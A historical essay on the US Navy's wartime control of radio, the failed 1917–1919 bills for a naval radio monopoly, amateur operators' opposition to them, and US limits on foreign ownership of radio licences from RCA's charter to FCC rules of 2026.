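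Howeth presents the 1918 act as a restatement of what Congress had intended in 1910. Chappell and Kenyon better explain why a second law was necessary. The 1910 act had allowed suits against the government but had not protected its suppliers.

Protection against patent claims let factories make triodes for the government despite the dispute between Marconi and De Forest. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, built 15 experimental radiotelephones with tubes in March 1917. By the end of the war the Navy had put about 1,000 of an improved version on submarine chasers, destroyers and battleships. Enormous military demand also contributed to this growth, as did AT&T's purchase of De Forest's triode patent in 1917, although AT&T still lacked rights to Fleming's patent. The protection covered only government work, so the deadlock returned when companies wanted to sell tubes to the public.

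It also helped the Navy standardise its equipment. The Navy's own receiver designs, completed by 1915, included features that Howeth calls "definite infringements". Because suppliers were willing to build from those designs, the Navy could order the same set from several factories, and operators who changed ships no longer had to learn a new installation.

To get more than 10,000 sets built, Commander Stanford Hooper, head of the Navy's radio division, abandoned competitive bidding. He assigned each company the equipment it was best suited to make and gave it two days to name a price. If he suspected profiteering, he ordered the work at cost plus 10 per cent. So that the Army and Navy would not compete for factories, the Army took priority at General Electric and Western Electric, and the Navy at many smaller companies.

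Hooper wanted at least two suppliers for every item. When only one company could make something, he told it to teach a second. A few companies objected but, in Howeth's account, changed their minds at the mere suggestion that the government might take over their plants. The Navy's histories claim that no ship had to wait for radio equipment. Patent law alone could not have achieved this, because manufacturers needed to know how to make an invention as well as have the right to use it.

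In 1921 a board representing the War, Navy and Justice departments finished examining 1,400 contracts, under which the government had bought radio apparatus worth $40.4 million since 1910. Seven companies had asked for $14.9 million for patent infringement, and 17 others had not named a sum. American Marconi first listed 350 patents as infringed and then cut the list to four. The board recommended paying $2.87 million in all, about 7 per cent of the price of the equipment, including $1.25 million for American Marconi. Congress shelved the bills to pay these awards because it wanted the Court of Claims to decide. In 1935 that court was still ruling on four patents, including Fleming's, in *Marconi Wireless Telegraph Co. of America v. United States* (Green, 1935).

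### The return of the stations

Naval control continued after the armistice of November 1918. The Navy returned the Belmar station to American Marconi in February 1919, once Otter Cliffs could take over Belmar's work. Wilson did not approve the return of the other stations until 11 July 1919, and he set the date at 1 March 1920, almost 16 months after the armistice.

The Navy had few stations left to return because it had bought most of the commercial coastal stations in 1918. That purchase did not include New Brunswick and American Marconi's three other high-powered stations. By March 1920 RCA had taken over American Marconi's business, so it received the four stations that American Marconi had lost in 1917.

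After the purchases, private companies did not yet have enough coastal stations to serve the public, and the Navy needed permission from Congress to carry commercial messages in their place. In June 1920, as Howeth records, Congress allowed the Navy to do so for two years wherever private service was inadequate. Congress extended the permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

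## The Navy's campaign for a permanent monopoly, 1916–1919

The Navy had hoped to keep the stations permanently. It began asking Congress for lasting control of commercial radio before the United States entered the war, and Daniels was still asking eight months after the armistice. Joshua Alexander, a Missouri Democrat who chaired the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries, introduced two bills to give the Navy this control. His committee held hearings on H.R. 19350 in January 1917 and on H.R. 13159 in December 1918, but sent neither to the full House.

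### The bill of 1917

On 21 November 1916 the Department of Commerce invited officials and radio companies to discuss a draft law written by a committee of several government departments. Howeth (1963) summarises the draft and the objections of Edward Nally, American Marconi's vice-president and general manager, in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*. Representative Alexander introduced the draft in the House almost unchanged.

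The draft would have kept private radio legal but let naval stations compete with the companies in carrying messages for the public. The Secretary of Commerce would have set the companies' rates but not the Navy's. The Navy could also have bought, at a reasonable valuation, any coastal station whose owner wished to sell. Nally objected that the Navy could undercut the companies until they gave up, and that the draft didn't say who would decide what valuation was reasonable.

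Other sections would have kept the companies from growing. The Secretary of Commerce could refuse to license a new station that would seriously interfere with an existing one, and could decide before a station was built whether to license its apparatus. Nally thought this would let one official's opinion block a new invention. The draft also limited the number of shore stations and barred changes to the equipment in existing ones.

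It would also have closed the frequencies between 75 and 1,500 to commercial use. Howeth gives no unit, but if he means kilocycles (now called kilohertz), the band ran from 200 to 4,000 metres. The 1912 act had kept private stations out of a much narrower band, from 600 to 1,600 metres. Companies would have had only a restricted set of frequencies for messages between ship and shore. The President could have closed or taken over stations at his own discretion, with compensation, whereas the 1912 act allowed this only in war or "public peril or disaster".

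The engineers at the meeting sided with the companies. Arthur Kennelly, a Harvard professor and president of the Institute of Radio Engineers, wrote that peacetime regulation could degenerate into confiscation or drive existing companies out of business, and that it had slowed invention in European countries where the government owned the system. David Sarnoff, who read Kennelly's letter aloud and then made a similar protest, had a stake in the outcome because he was a manager at American Marconi as well as the institute's secretary. Howeth's account of the meeting comes from The Wireless Age, which American Marconi published.

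### Daniels's case for a monopoly

Daniels thought the bill too weak. Marconi Service News (1917), American Marconi's staff magazine, printed long extracts from a letter he sent about it on 26 December 1916. He wanted the Navy to buy every coastal and commercial station in the United States, Alaska, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Swan Islands within two years, and the government to stop licensing such stations after that. The bill as drafted let owners refuse to sell, but under Daniels's amendment those who refused would have been left with stations they could not legally use.

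Daniels's main reason was interference. One station had to wait for another to finish, and operators, who were under no common discipline, wasted more time quarrelling over the air. Rival stations duplicated each other's work. The confusion became dangerous when a ship was in distress, because many operators called at once to offer help, get news or satisfy their curiosity. He added that most foreign governments either ran radio as a monopoly or controlled it so strictly that the effect was the same.

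The following March, Daniels developed the point about interference in the letter to Wilson that he decided not to send. He wrote that a radio transmitter sends its energy in all directions and that an area has room for only a limited number of communications at once. Nobody could hold title to any part of the medium, so "unless somebody controls the means of transmission, nobody can succeed in it". He concluded that radio was a "natural Government monopoly".

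The premises were largely right for the equipment of the day, but they show only that somebody must decide who transmits, when and on what frequency, not that the same body must own the stations and carry the messages. Alexander's bill already offered a milder remedy, which was to refuse licences to stations that would interfere with others. The spread of continuous-wave transmitters was also making room for more stations.

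Daniels also argued that the Navy needed the stations before a war began. The power to take them over in wartime was not enough, he wrote in December, because they had to be in government hands "before the first hint of possible hostilities". In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, Daniels (1917) repeated this on 30 March and said that private stations had been a serious menace to American neutrality for two and a half years. Sayville gave him some grounds for the claim about neutrality. But the Navy took control of the country's stations on 7 April 1917, the day after the declaration of war, using only the powers in the 1912 act. If private ownership delayed the Navy by only a day, readiness was a weak reason for buying all the stations.

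### The companies' reply

Nally answered Daniels in print and then, on 18 January 1917, before Alexander's committee. Supporters of the bill had told the committee that the companies were willing, even anxious, to sell their coastal stations. Nally said that nobody had authority to say so for American Marconi. The company leased sets to ships with an operator and a promise of service, and the coastal stations were part of that service. He admitted that the stations made little money on their own, but said the same was true of telephone exchanges and railway terminals.

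In testimony published in the March issue of Marconi Service News (1917), the company's president, John Griggs, said that besides handling messages, the stations provided ships in port with spare parts, repairs and replacements for sick operators. About 500 ships in the Atlantic trade leased Marconi sets on these terms, and he doubted that the Navy could look after them. Griggs also said that two naval officers, Todd and Captain William Bullard, had admitted at the hearings that the bill was meant to force the company out of its coastal stations. Daniels's letter lends this some support, because he had written that opening naval stations to commercial business "discourages the extension of any existing commercial systems".

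On military need, Nally argued that the government already had every power it could want. It could license stations, suspend them, and put in its own people to run them or censor their messages. It had used all these powers since 1914, he said, "and no lack of authority is complained of". Yet American Marconi was now relying on a power it had disputed in 1914, when it complained that the Navy had no authority to censor the Siasconset station and went to court over it.

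Nally also asked how the Navy would run a transatlantic service. American Marconi's stations in New Jersey worked with British Marconi's stations in Wales. He also questioned whether private German stations would keep communicating with Sayville and Tuckerton if the American government bought those two stations, although both were already exchanging messages with Germany under naval control. His objection about the British stations was stronger, because British Marconi had no reason to help the Navy replace its American affiliate.

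His main argument concerned invention. If Congress had given the Navy a monopoly of the early telephone, he asked, would the United States have built the largest telephone system in the world? Companies had invested $40 million in American radio, and Britain and Germany had left development to private firms whose factories and staff they could call on in wartime.

American Marconi had stayed with spark transmitters while other companies developed continuous waves, and the Navy had pushed one of those companies, Federal Telegraph, to build more powerful equipment. According to Sturgeon's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*, Federal had been unable to build an arc transmitter of more than 30 kilowatts when the Navy ordered a 100-kilowatt one for the Panama Canal Zone in 1913. The company protested, then took the contract without guaranteeing success. The transmitter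 worked, and the Navy went on to order arcs of 200 and 350 kilowatts. This is evidence that a demanding government customer can speed up invention, but not that a government monopoly would. The Navy had chosen Federal's arc after testing it against a competitor's spark transmitter, and under a monopoly fewer firms would have had a reason to build a competing transmitter.

The bill died without a vote. Howeth says that the United States broke off relations with Germany before the hearings ended, and that officials then had more urgent business. But the printed record, *Radio communication, hearings on H. R. 19350, to regulate radio communication* (1917), covers 11 to 26 January, and the break came on 3 February. A member of the committee later said that it had refused to report the bill, which implies that the war was not the only obstacle.

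### Buying the stations without a vote

The seizure of April 1917 let the Navy use the stations during the war. To keep them afterwards, it needed either a new law or the owners' agreement to sell, and in 1918 the owners agreed.

Howeth attributes the purchases to fear of British control. In 1915 British Marconi negotiated with General Electric to buy Alexanderson alternators and have exclusive use of them, but wartime pressure on Britain's foreign exchange ended the talks. The Marconi companies later tried to buy Federal Telegraph's arc patents. Either deal would have given them the high-powered continuous-wave transmitter they lacked.

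The Navy bought Federal's patents and stations itself. The Wikipedia article *Federal Telegraph Company* gives a price of $1.6 million and an effective date of 15 May 1918, but Howeth's chapter on the campaign confirms neither. Federal had little bargaining power because the Navy already controlled its stations, with no date set for returning them, and military orders kept its factory busy. Sturgeon reports that these orders raised its workforce from a few dozen before 1916 to 300.

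The Navy turned next to American Marconi. Naval officials persuaded the US Shipping Board, the government agency in charge of merchant shipping, to buy the radio sets on American seagoing ships, and the Navy bought the company's coastal stations. *Marconi Wireless* (1918), a cable item in New Zealand's Evening Post, dates the official announcement to 4 December, more than three weeks after the armistice. According to Radio Broadcast, the purchase covered all the company's low- and medium-powered coastal stations, including those in Alaska.

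In its announcement in Marconi Service News (1919), the company mentioned the sets on about 300 ships then under government control. It said the two sides had based the terms on what the stations and sets could earn, and it praised Daniels for his fairness, but it gave no price. Howeth also gives no price and doesn't identify the appropriation that paid for either purchase. Because the owners agreed to sell, the Navy needed only money, not a law allowing it to take their property. It evidently found the money without asking Congress to vote on the purchases.

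American Marconi apparently sold its coastal business in the hope that the government would leave its transoceanic service alone. It kept its four high-powered stations and described that service, which competed with the cables, as by far the most important part of its business. In announcing the sale, the company said it believed the government would now have no reason to seek control of those stations. Eight days later, Daniels asked Congress for them as well.

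### The hearings of December 1918

The 1918 bill, H.R. 13159, was separate from the old Alexander bill, although Howeth treats it as a revival, and contemporary descriptions suggest that it was stronger. The earlier bill would have let private companies keep their transoceanic stations and any coastal stations they refused to sell. The New York Herald (1918) said the 1918 bill provided for permanent government ownership. A newspaper report of 19 December, *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, says that it covered all wireless stations and calls it an administration bill. It was therefore much closer to what Daniels had recommended in December 1916, though its official title was only "A bill to further regulate radio communication".

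The House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries held hearings on five days between 12 and 19 December. The transcript, *Hearings before the Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries* (1919), runs to 476 pages. Daniels opened by describing the network the Navy had built during the war. He praised the Navy's foresight in buying the Federal and Marconi stations and asked for a law to make its control permanent. He still needed the law because the purchases did not stop anyone from building new stations. Once the government's wartime powers lapsed, American Marconi could build another chain along the coast and go back to leasing sets to ships.

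The purchases hurt the Navy's case. George Edmonds, a Pennsylvania Republican, told Daniels that after the committee refused to bring out a bill for buying wireless apparatus, the Navy bought it anyway with the government's money and "took over the commercial systems without the consent of Congress". He accused Daniels of forcing a monopoly on the government.

Todd, by then Director of Naval Communications, offered an amendment to placate the amateurs, but the companies still opposed the bill, again led by American Marconi, with help from a group called the National Wireless Association. On the last day only one witness spoke for the bill, a student of electro-physics from New Jersey, who said that government ownership would stimulate invention and secure fairer treatment for inventors. The committee put off its decision until after Christmas. On 16 January 1919 it voted unanimously to table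 the bill, and Congress never took it up again.

### Why the bill failed

Howeth gives two main reasons for the bill's failure, the companies' lobbying and the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans won both houses of Congress. The elections cannot have affected the bill as directly as he suggests, because the new members did not take their seats until March 1919. The committee that tabled the bill was the old one, with Alexander still in the chair, and its Democrats voted with its Republicans. But because of the elections, supporters had less than seven weeks to get the bill through both houses before a less friendly Congress took over, and a Democrat on the committee had little to gain by fighting for it.

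American Marconi had made much the same case when it lobbied against the first bill in January 1917, and the committee had not reported that bill either. The companies' opposition helps explain why both bills failed, but not why the committee voted unanimously against the second after merely letting the first lapse.

By then the fighting had ended. Congress had accepted government control of communications as a war measure. Voteview's *65th Congress > House > Vote 178* (1918) records that on 5 July 1918 the House voted 222 to 4 to let the President take over any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system for the duration of the war, with just compensation. Six months later a committee of the same House would not make the arrangement permanent for radio alone. The Navy's purchases had also given members a grievance unrelated to interference or invention. Even a congressman who favoured public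 ownership could resent a department that had bought an industry before asking for approval.

Discontent with the Post Office may have added to the reluctance. Wilson used the powers granted in July to place the country's telephones and telegraphs under Postmaster General Albert Burleson from 1 August 1918, and the government kept them for a year. The public soon complained about higher charges, which did not help the argument that a government department could run a communications business better than a company. But Howeth does not list the Post Office among the causes, and the worst trouble, a strike by New England's telephone operators, came in April 1919, after the committee had tabled the radio bill. There is better evidence that the purchases contributed, because Howeth reports a heated argument about them at the hearing.

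### Daniels's proposals of July 1919

After the defeat, every senior naval official except Daniels turned instead to a plan for a strong private company under American control. The matter was urgent because, according to Howeth (1963) in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, British Marconi had gone back to General Electric after the armistice and offered $3,048,000 for 24 alternator transmitters, which it wanted for its exclusive use. General Electric preferred to collect royalties, and British Marconi offered another $1 million towards the cost of development. Hooper heard of the talks and warned Daniels.

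Naval officers also saw American communications and trade at stake. In a lecture that October, Bryant pointed out that only one cable, a French one, ran from the United States to continental Europe without touching foreign soil on the way. He said Britain's trade followed its communications. An American company with the alternator could offer another route without an act of Congress.

Daniels kept seeking a permanent monopoly. On 19 July 1919 he also sent the leaders of both houses a bill to let naval stations carry commercial messages, which was the modest part of his programme and the most successful. The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries took up the question on 26 September, according to the catalogue entry for its *Authorizing Use of Radio Stations Under Control of Navy Department* (1919). Congress gave temporary permission in June 1920.

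His second letter, of 24 July, asked for much more. It proposed that Congress commission a study of radio, let the President set aside bands of wavelengths for ships, aircraft and transoceanic service, and make both ship-to-shore and international radio government monopolies under the Navy. Wilson had approved the return of the seized stations to their owners only 13 days earlier.

In the same letter, Daniels left room for private business. He wanted authority to help American companies sell radio apparatus and build stations abroad, and to let them use government-owned patents in exchange for payment or rights to their own patents. The Navy could have traded the patents it had bought from Federal. Under this plan, the Navy would have run the service at home while private firms expanded American radio overseas. Congress did not act on it.

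In November 1919 The Wireless Age reported talk of a compromise in which an American-controlled company would run a government-authorised monopoly. The magazine expected no commitment from the government until Daniels accepted that Congress would not pass the law he wanted. Daniels never quite accepted this, but according to Howeth, he did accept in his final annual report, for the fiscal year 1920, that a single private company should have a monopoly on radio if the Navy could not.

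## The amateurs' resistance to a Navy monopoly

Amateur wireless operators joined the radio companies in opposing the bill of 1918. There were thousands of them in the United States, and the Navy had kept them off the air since April 1917. Amateurs' own histories credit them with defeating the bill, although their largest organisation may have supported its predecessor.

### Who the amateurs were

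Amateurs bought or built their own sets and exchanged Morse code for pleasure. No law restricted them before 1912, and United States Early Radio History notes that they sometimes dominated the airwaves in the crowded north-east. The original bill for the Radio Act of 1912 made no provision for them. Congress amended it to recognise amateur stations but generally limited them to a wavelength of 200 metres and a power of one kilowatt. Gernsback (1912) had proposed the 200-metre limit in a magazine editorial, but he had also proposed letting amateurs use wavelengths above 1,000 metres, which Congress did not grant.

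A spark station on 200 metres usually reached a few hundred miles. In 1914 Hiram Percy Maxim, an inventor in Hartford, Connecticut, and Clarence Tuska founded the American Radio Relay League (ARRL) so that amateurs could pass messages from station to station. The League's magazine, QST (February 1917), reported that on New Year's Eve a message from Philadelphia had travelled through Albany, Chicago and Dallas to New Orleans. The operators were unpaid, and some had spent close to $1,000 on their stations.

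Estimates of the number of amateurs varied enormously. The League had just over 3,000 members in the spring of 1917, and QST put the number of amateurs relaying messages at about 5,000. Gernsback's *War and the Radio Amateur* (1917) claimed more than 300,000. *The Wayback Machine*, Continelli's history of amateur radio, gives 5,719 licensed operators for 1920, after the Navy had let amateurs return, so there were probably also thousands of licence holders before the war. Gernsback's figure is believable only if it includes people who just listened, since they needed no licence, and even then it looks inflated.

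### The shutdown and war service

As war approached, the League tried to persuade the government to let amateurs keep at least their receivers. QST's editorial *War?* (March 1917) argued that a thousand loyal amateurs listening along the coasts every night would soon notice anyone using wireless for the enemy. Gernsback thought closing the stations would not stop spies. In Europe, he wrote, spies had hidden transmitters in touring cars and kept moving, and only listeners spread across the country were likely to catch them. But he promised not to raise "a single word of protest" if the government decided otherwise.

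The government closed the stations anyway. QST's *War!* (1917) printed the order, which a naval lieutenant had signed under the heading of the Department of Commerce. Amateurs had to take down their antennas, disconnect their sets, and return a form confirming that they had complied. Anyone who failed to return it could expect "a rigid investigation".

The ban on receiving was harder to justify than the ban on transmitting, because a receiver could not interfere with naval messages, though its owner could copy them down. Officials still treated receivers as dangerous. White cites a San Jose newspaper report of a city manager who considered it treason to possess a wireless station.

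Enforcement varied from city to city. According to *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history by the amateur W2PA, the sheriff and police in Buffalo, New York, had closed more than 300 stations by mid-April. In Baltimore, "sealing parties" from the local radio club closed more than 235, some while the owners were out. The club claimed that nobody had yet closed any stations in Washington and that some in Philadelphia were still operating.

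That summer QST suggested that amateurs test their transmitters with a "phantom antenna", which absorbs the power instead of radiating it. Lieutenant Commander Reed Fawell of the Navy replied that all the usual amateur experiments had to stop. The magazine complained in September that its readers could now only "read radio books and think radio thoughts", and that they would be free to do so "until we become Germanized". It then suspended publication for 19 months.

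The League had meanwhile offered the government its members' services, including help in finding secret stations. The Navy was short of operators, and officials asked Maxim and the League's general manager, Arthur Hebert, to help recruit some for patrol stations along the coasts. Pay started at $30 a month. Most volunteers joined a class of the Naval Reserve. The class required them to send and receive ten words of Morse a minute, according to ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I* (2017).

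Continelli counts almost 5,000 amateurs who served in uniform. If he is right, most of the country's licensed amateurs must have enlisted. The Navy still had to teach them its procedures and codes, but they already knew Morse and could operate a receiver.

One amateur, the wealthy yachtsman Alessandro Fabbri, contributed a whole station on Mount Desert Island in Maine. This was evidently the Otter Cliffs site, where the Navy received signals from Europe so clearly. The Navy took over the station, made Fabbri an ensign and put him in command, and he improved it largely with his own money. Continelli says it often handled 20,000 words a day.

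### The League's position in 1917

The League had been on better terms with the government before the war. Howeth says that every other amateur association opposed the bill of January 1917, and that the League under Maxim surprised them when it "vigorously supported the measure". His notes for this passage cite The Wireless Age, which belonged to American Marconi, the bill's leading opponent, so the magazine was reporting on its owner's opponents.

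QST partly supports Howeth's account. Its February issue went to press while Maxim was still waiting for the date of his hearing in Washington. The editors wrote that Maxim had been working on the problem of interference for months and might be able to get something into "the new law" to control it. They did not criticise the bill, and they praised the government's "policy of paternal encouragement" towards amateurs.

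The League had practical reasons to want stricter rules. The radio district that included New York City had more than 1,000 licensed stations, most of them within 50 miles of the city centre, and operators there could not communicate satisfactorily over long distances until after midnight. The worst offenders used badly tuned spark sets whose signals spread from 200 to 500 metres, in breach of the 1912 act, but the nearest inspector might be hundreds of miles away. QST asked its readers whether the government should appoint some of the best amateurs as deputy inspectors.

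The League also feared what officials might do if amateurs annoyed them. The same issue reported that the War Department had stopped the licensing of amateur stations south of Austin, Texas, and that the official who passed on the news blamed the behaviour of amateurs there. The editors had just returned from Washington expecting "a very heavy hand" if the government had to step in. Supporting the bill may have looked like a way to keep the government's goodwill.

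The League's members also had less to lose than the companies, because Daniels's proposal to buy out private radio covered coastal and commercial stations but not amateurs' home sets.

Even so, "vigorously" may be too strong. The February issue did not ask members to support the bill, and the editorials in the March issue of QST (1917), published after the hearings, did not mention it. A League campaigning hard for the bill would surely have told its members. Maxim probably backed it as a cure for interference, at a time when he could expect amateurs to stay on the air.

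### The campaign against the bill of 1918

By December 1918 he had no such assurance. The new bill covered all wireless stations, and the Navy had kept amateur stations closed for 20 months. But the League was in no condition to fight it. According to Continelli, all its memberships had lapsed, and it had $33 in the treasury and owed $4,700 for printing. He also says that 80 per cent of amateurs were still overseas. That can hardly be right, because many had served at naval stations and training schools in the United States.

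Maxim and the other directors paid for an appeal themselves. They sent a blue card to every amateur they could trace, or to his family, asking for letters to Congress against the House bill and a similar one in the Senate. Families wrote more often than the amateurs did. A post on QRZ, an amateur radio website, quotes Clinton DeSoto's history of the hobby on the "shaky plea" of many mothers who had lost sons in the war and wanted Congress to save a pastime their sons would never enjoy again.

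Continelli says thousands of letters reached Washington in a campaign he dates to 1919. The committee voted only about five weeks after the hearings opened, so the letters had little time to influence the outcome.

Amateurs also testified. On the last day of the hearings, Paul Godley, a radio engineer from New Jersey, spoke for the Radio Club of America, which opposed the bill. According to *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, he told the committee that if it decided to pass the bill anyway, amateurs should be able to get licences for both sending and receiving, and to put their stations anywhere except within five miles of a naval station.

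Gernsback had promised to stay silent only about a wartime closure, and he attacked the bill in print. He headed his January 1919 editorial "Prussianizing the American Ether", and his February issue carried a cartoon of Alexander, the bill's sponsor, in Prussian military dress. (MDWiki, which describes both, calls Alexander the Secretary of Commerce, a post he did not yet hold.) The comparison with Germany was shrewd so soon after the war, because Americans had been fighting what they called Prussian militarism and the bill would have put a means of communication under a military department in peacetime. But the February issue could have had little effect on the committee, which voted in mid-January.

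### The Navy's amendment and the amateurs' influence

The Navy saw that the amateurs were a problem, and Howeth says that Todd's amendment appeased them "to a large extent", but he doesn't give its terms. The Radio Club of America was still testifying against the bill on the last day, and Godley would have had little need to ask for sending and receiving licences if he thought the Navy had already guaranteed them. According to Continelli, the League appealed for the bill's defeat rather than better terms. The amendment may have won over amateurs who cared only about their own stations, but there is little sign that it satisfied their organisations.

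If Howeth is right about the amendment, the amateurs' opposition cannot have killed the bill, though their own historians are sure it did. Continelli writes that grassroots opposition overwhelmed Congress, and does not mention American Marconi's campaign. Jairam, in *Amateur radio advocacy*, writes in a heading that Maxim "won the day". The QRZ post credits the mothers' letters and a few sympathetic congressmen.

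These accounts overstate the effect of the amateurs' letters. The committee had refused to report the 1917 bill even though the League was at least friendly to it, so the committee didn't need a flood of letters to oppose government ownership. None of the amateurs' histories explains why the companies' lobbying and the anger over the Navy's purchases would not have been enough to stop government ownership in 1919.

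The letters may still help to explain why the vote was unanimous. Congressmen could easily oppose American Marconi because it was foreign-controlled and had an obvious financial interest in the result. Neither objection applied to a constituent whose son had served as a naval operator, so letters like hers would have made the bill awkward to defend even for members who distrusted the companies. The bill would likely have failed without the amateurs' opposition, but they probably made the defeat unanimous.

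### Back on the air

Amateur stations stayed closed after the bill was tabled, because the wartime order was still in force. The Navy lifted the ban on receiving on 12 April 1919. The League sold $7,500 of bonds to its members to resume publishing QST, and began pressing for permission to transmit.

The Navy first planned to let amateurs back on the air on 1 August 1919, then announced that they would have to wait until the President declared peace. Canada had let its amateurs back on in May. The American Radio Relay League suspected that Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels was holding on to his wartime powers until he could get a new law. The monopoly proposals he sent to Congress in July did not mention amateurs. The Navy still wanted to keep amateurs in practice in case it needed operators again, and in August it began sending them nightly Morse exercises from its Great Lakes station.

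The League took its complaint to Congress, where a member introduced a joint resolution that, according to Continelli, demanded an end to the restrictions. The Navy lifted the ban on transmitting in November 1919, evidently without needing to wait for the formal end of the war with Germany, which came in 1921.

The number of licensed amateurs rose from 5,719 in 1920 to 14,179 in 1922. They all crowded around 200 metres, and interference became as bad as Daniels had predicted. A spark station nominally on 200 metres spread its signal from about 150 to 250. But continuous waves eased the problem without a monopoly. In 1921 an $8 triode from RCA could outperform a 500-watt spark transmitter, and more than 50 continuous-wave stations could share the space one spark station filled. By 1924 few amateurs still used spark.

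Some amateurs escaped the crowding by moving to wavelengths near 100 metres, and found that their signals carried further there. In October 1924 an amateur in England exchanged messages with one in New Zealand, almost 12,000 miles away. These results support Nally's 1917 argument that private operators would make discoveries that a government monopoly might not. Amateurs still needed a public authority to divide up the spectrum. In July 1924 the Department of Commerce assigned them five bands, four at wavelengths of 80 metres or less, and allowed spark transmitters only in part of the band with the longest wavelengths.

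## Limits on foreign ownership, from RCA's charter to the Communications Act

In September 1919 General Electric bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi, but foreign investors could have regained control by buying shares, because the 1912 act did not limit foreign shareholding. RCA's founders therefore limited it in the company's articles of incorporation. Congress later imposed similar rules on every company with a radio licence.

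### RCA's own rules

According to Howeth's summary, RCA's articles required every director and officer to be a US citizen. Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 per cent of the stock, and their certificates had to carry the words "Foreign Share Certificate" on the face. The marking presumably let the company track foreign votes as shares changed hands.

The stock limit alone might not have kept British Marconi from controlling American Marconi. The British company sold General Electric 364,826 shares, and RCA set aside 2 million common shares to exchange for American Marconi's stock. If the exchange was one for one, British Marconi owned only about 18 per cent of American Marconi by 1919, far less than in 1905. Yet Howeth calls these "the controlling shares". A block of that size can control a company when small investors own the rest and few of them vote.

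RCA's limit applied to the combined holdings of all foreigners, so it was stricter than a limit on each shareholder would have been. American Marconi probably had many other foreign shareholders. During the war, the US Shipping Board asked the company to swear that US citizens owned more than half its stock, and Howeth reports that it could not.

The citizenship rule meant that foreign shareholders could elect only Americans as directors, but an American director could still take orders from abroad, as the directors of Sayville's owner had from Telefunken. RCA's limit on foreign votes reduced this risk because it made it harder for a foreign company to install directors who would obey it.

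### From a failed bill to public law

Officials had proposed both kinds of rule before RCA existed, in the Alexander bill of 1917. The bill would have limited how much of a radio company's stock foreigners could own and barred them from serving as officers. Howeth describes a spirited debate over these clauses but does not give the percentage of stock allowed. Edward Nally of American Marconi objected to much else in the draft but ignored the ownership clause when he discussed the bill at the Department of Commerce. According to Howeth, he did not want to reveal how much of his company's stock foreigners owned.

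The bill failed, but in 1919 British Marconi's directors believed that Congress might pass a similar law against foreign control of American stations. This made them more willing to sell, which helped to create RCA. RCA, a private company, then adopted the kind of rule that Congress had declined to enact.

Congress enacted it eight years later in the Radio Act of 1927. Section 12, reprinted in *Radio Laws of the United States* (Udell, 1972), denied a station licence to foreign citizens, foreign governments and companies organised under foreign law. It also excluded any company "of which any officer or director is an alien", or in which "more than one-fifth of the capital stock may be voted by aliens", their representatives, or foreign governments or companies. A licence holder could not transfer its licence to any of these either.

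The one-fifth limit and the ban on foreign officers and directors matched RCA's own rules, so RCA already complied. The match suggests that the drafters had RCA in mind, though they may have taken the idea from the 1917 bill.

Section 12 limited only the stock that foreigners could vote, so they could own any amount of non-voting stock. It also did not mention parent companies, so a British firm could buy control of an American holding company, which could then own all the shares of a licensed company. On paper the licence holder's only shareholder would be American, and the government would have had to argue that the holding company was merely representing foreigners.

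Congress addressed both weaknesses in section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934, the law that created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A company could not hold a licence if foreigners owned or voted "more than one-fifth of the capital stock", so the limit now covered owning shares as well as voting them. Congress kept the ban on foreign officers and directors.

Congress made the limit on direct ownership absolute but let the FCC decide whether to enforce the limit on parent companies. The FCC could refuse or revoke the licence of a company controlled by another corporation if any of the parent's officers or more than one-fourth of its directors were foreign, or if foreigners owned or voted "more than one-fourth of the capital stock". It could do so only "if the Commission finds that the public interest will be served" by the refusal or revocation.

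As worded, the act allows a parent company to have more than 25 per cent foreign ownership unless the FCC finds a reason to object. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says that companies instead ask for approval in advance, and it treats 25 per cent as the ceiling unless the FCC has approved more.

### Why 20 per cent and 25 per cent are different limits

If a company with a broadcasting licence has 100 voting shares, foreigners may own up to 20 of them. If they buy one more, the company can no longer hold its licence, and section 310 gives the FCC no power to make an exception.

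Now suppose that an American parent, Harbor Holdings, owns all 100 shares of Harbor Radio and has issued 100 shares of its own. Foreigners may own 25 of the parent's shares without approval. Before they buy a twenty-sixth, the parent should ask the FCC, which can approve a higher percentage, even one above 49 per cent.

Foreigners can also use both routes at once. If they own 20 of Harbor Radio's shares directly and Harbor Holdings owns the other 80, they can still own a quarter of Harbor Holdings. Their total claim on Harbor Radio's profits is then

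20% + (25% × 80%) = 40%

without exceeding either limit. They would not have 40 per cent of the votes, because the parent's management would cast all 80 of its votes as a block.

Because of this difference, a foreign investor who wants more than a fifth of a station has good reason to buy into its parent company instead. If the station has no parent, its owners can create one. The absolute limit therefore affects how companies arrange their ownership more than how much foreign money they can accept.

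### How Congress relaxed the rules

The 1934 limits applied to every kind of station licence, including those for private aircraft and amateurs. Congress made an exception for some foreign pilots' radios in 1958 and let the FCC authorise foreign amateurs in 1964. The U.S. Code's current *Title 47—Telecommunications* applies the stock limits only to broadcasters, certain aviation services and common carriers (companies, such as telephone networks, that carry messages for the public). Foreign governments still cannot hold any station licence.

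In 1996 Congress ended the restrictions on foreign officers and directors of licensed companies and their parent companies, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a legal reference website. A foreign citizen can now run an American broadcaster, which RCA's articles would not have allowed. The one-fifth limit on direct foreign ownership remains.

A company can ask the FCC for a "declaratory ruling" on whether to allow foreign ownership of more than 25 per cent in the company's parent. The FCC's Office of International Affairs leads these reviews, and its Media Bureau handles broadcast licences. According to an FCC news release (2026), staff examine a request before any change of ownership goes through. They look at the total foreign stake and, in some cases, a single investor's stake.

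In April 2025 the FCC proposed to put more of this practice into formal rules, and it adopted them on 29 January 2026. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026) specifies, among other things, which company counts as the controlling US parent of a common carrier. This matters because there may be several companies above the licence holder, each with different shareholders. Latham & Watkins' *FCC Streamlines Foreign Ownership Rules and Codifies Existing Practices* adds that privately held companies can now use remedial procedures previously reserved for public ones. The rules took effect on 11 May 2026, according to *Revisions to FCC Foreign Ownership Rules Take Effect May 11, 2026* (Reed, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026).

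### Rules for foreign adversaries

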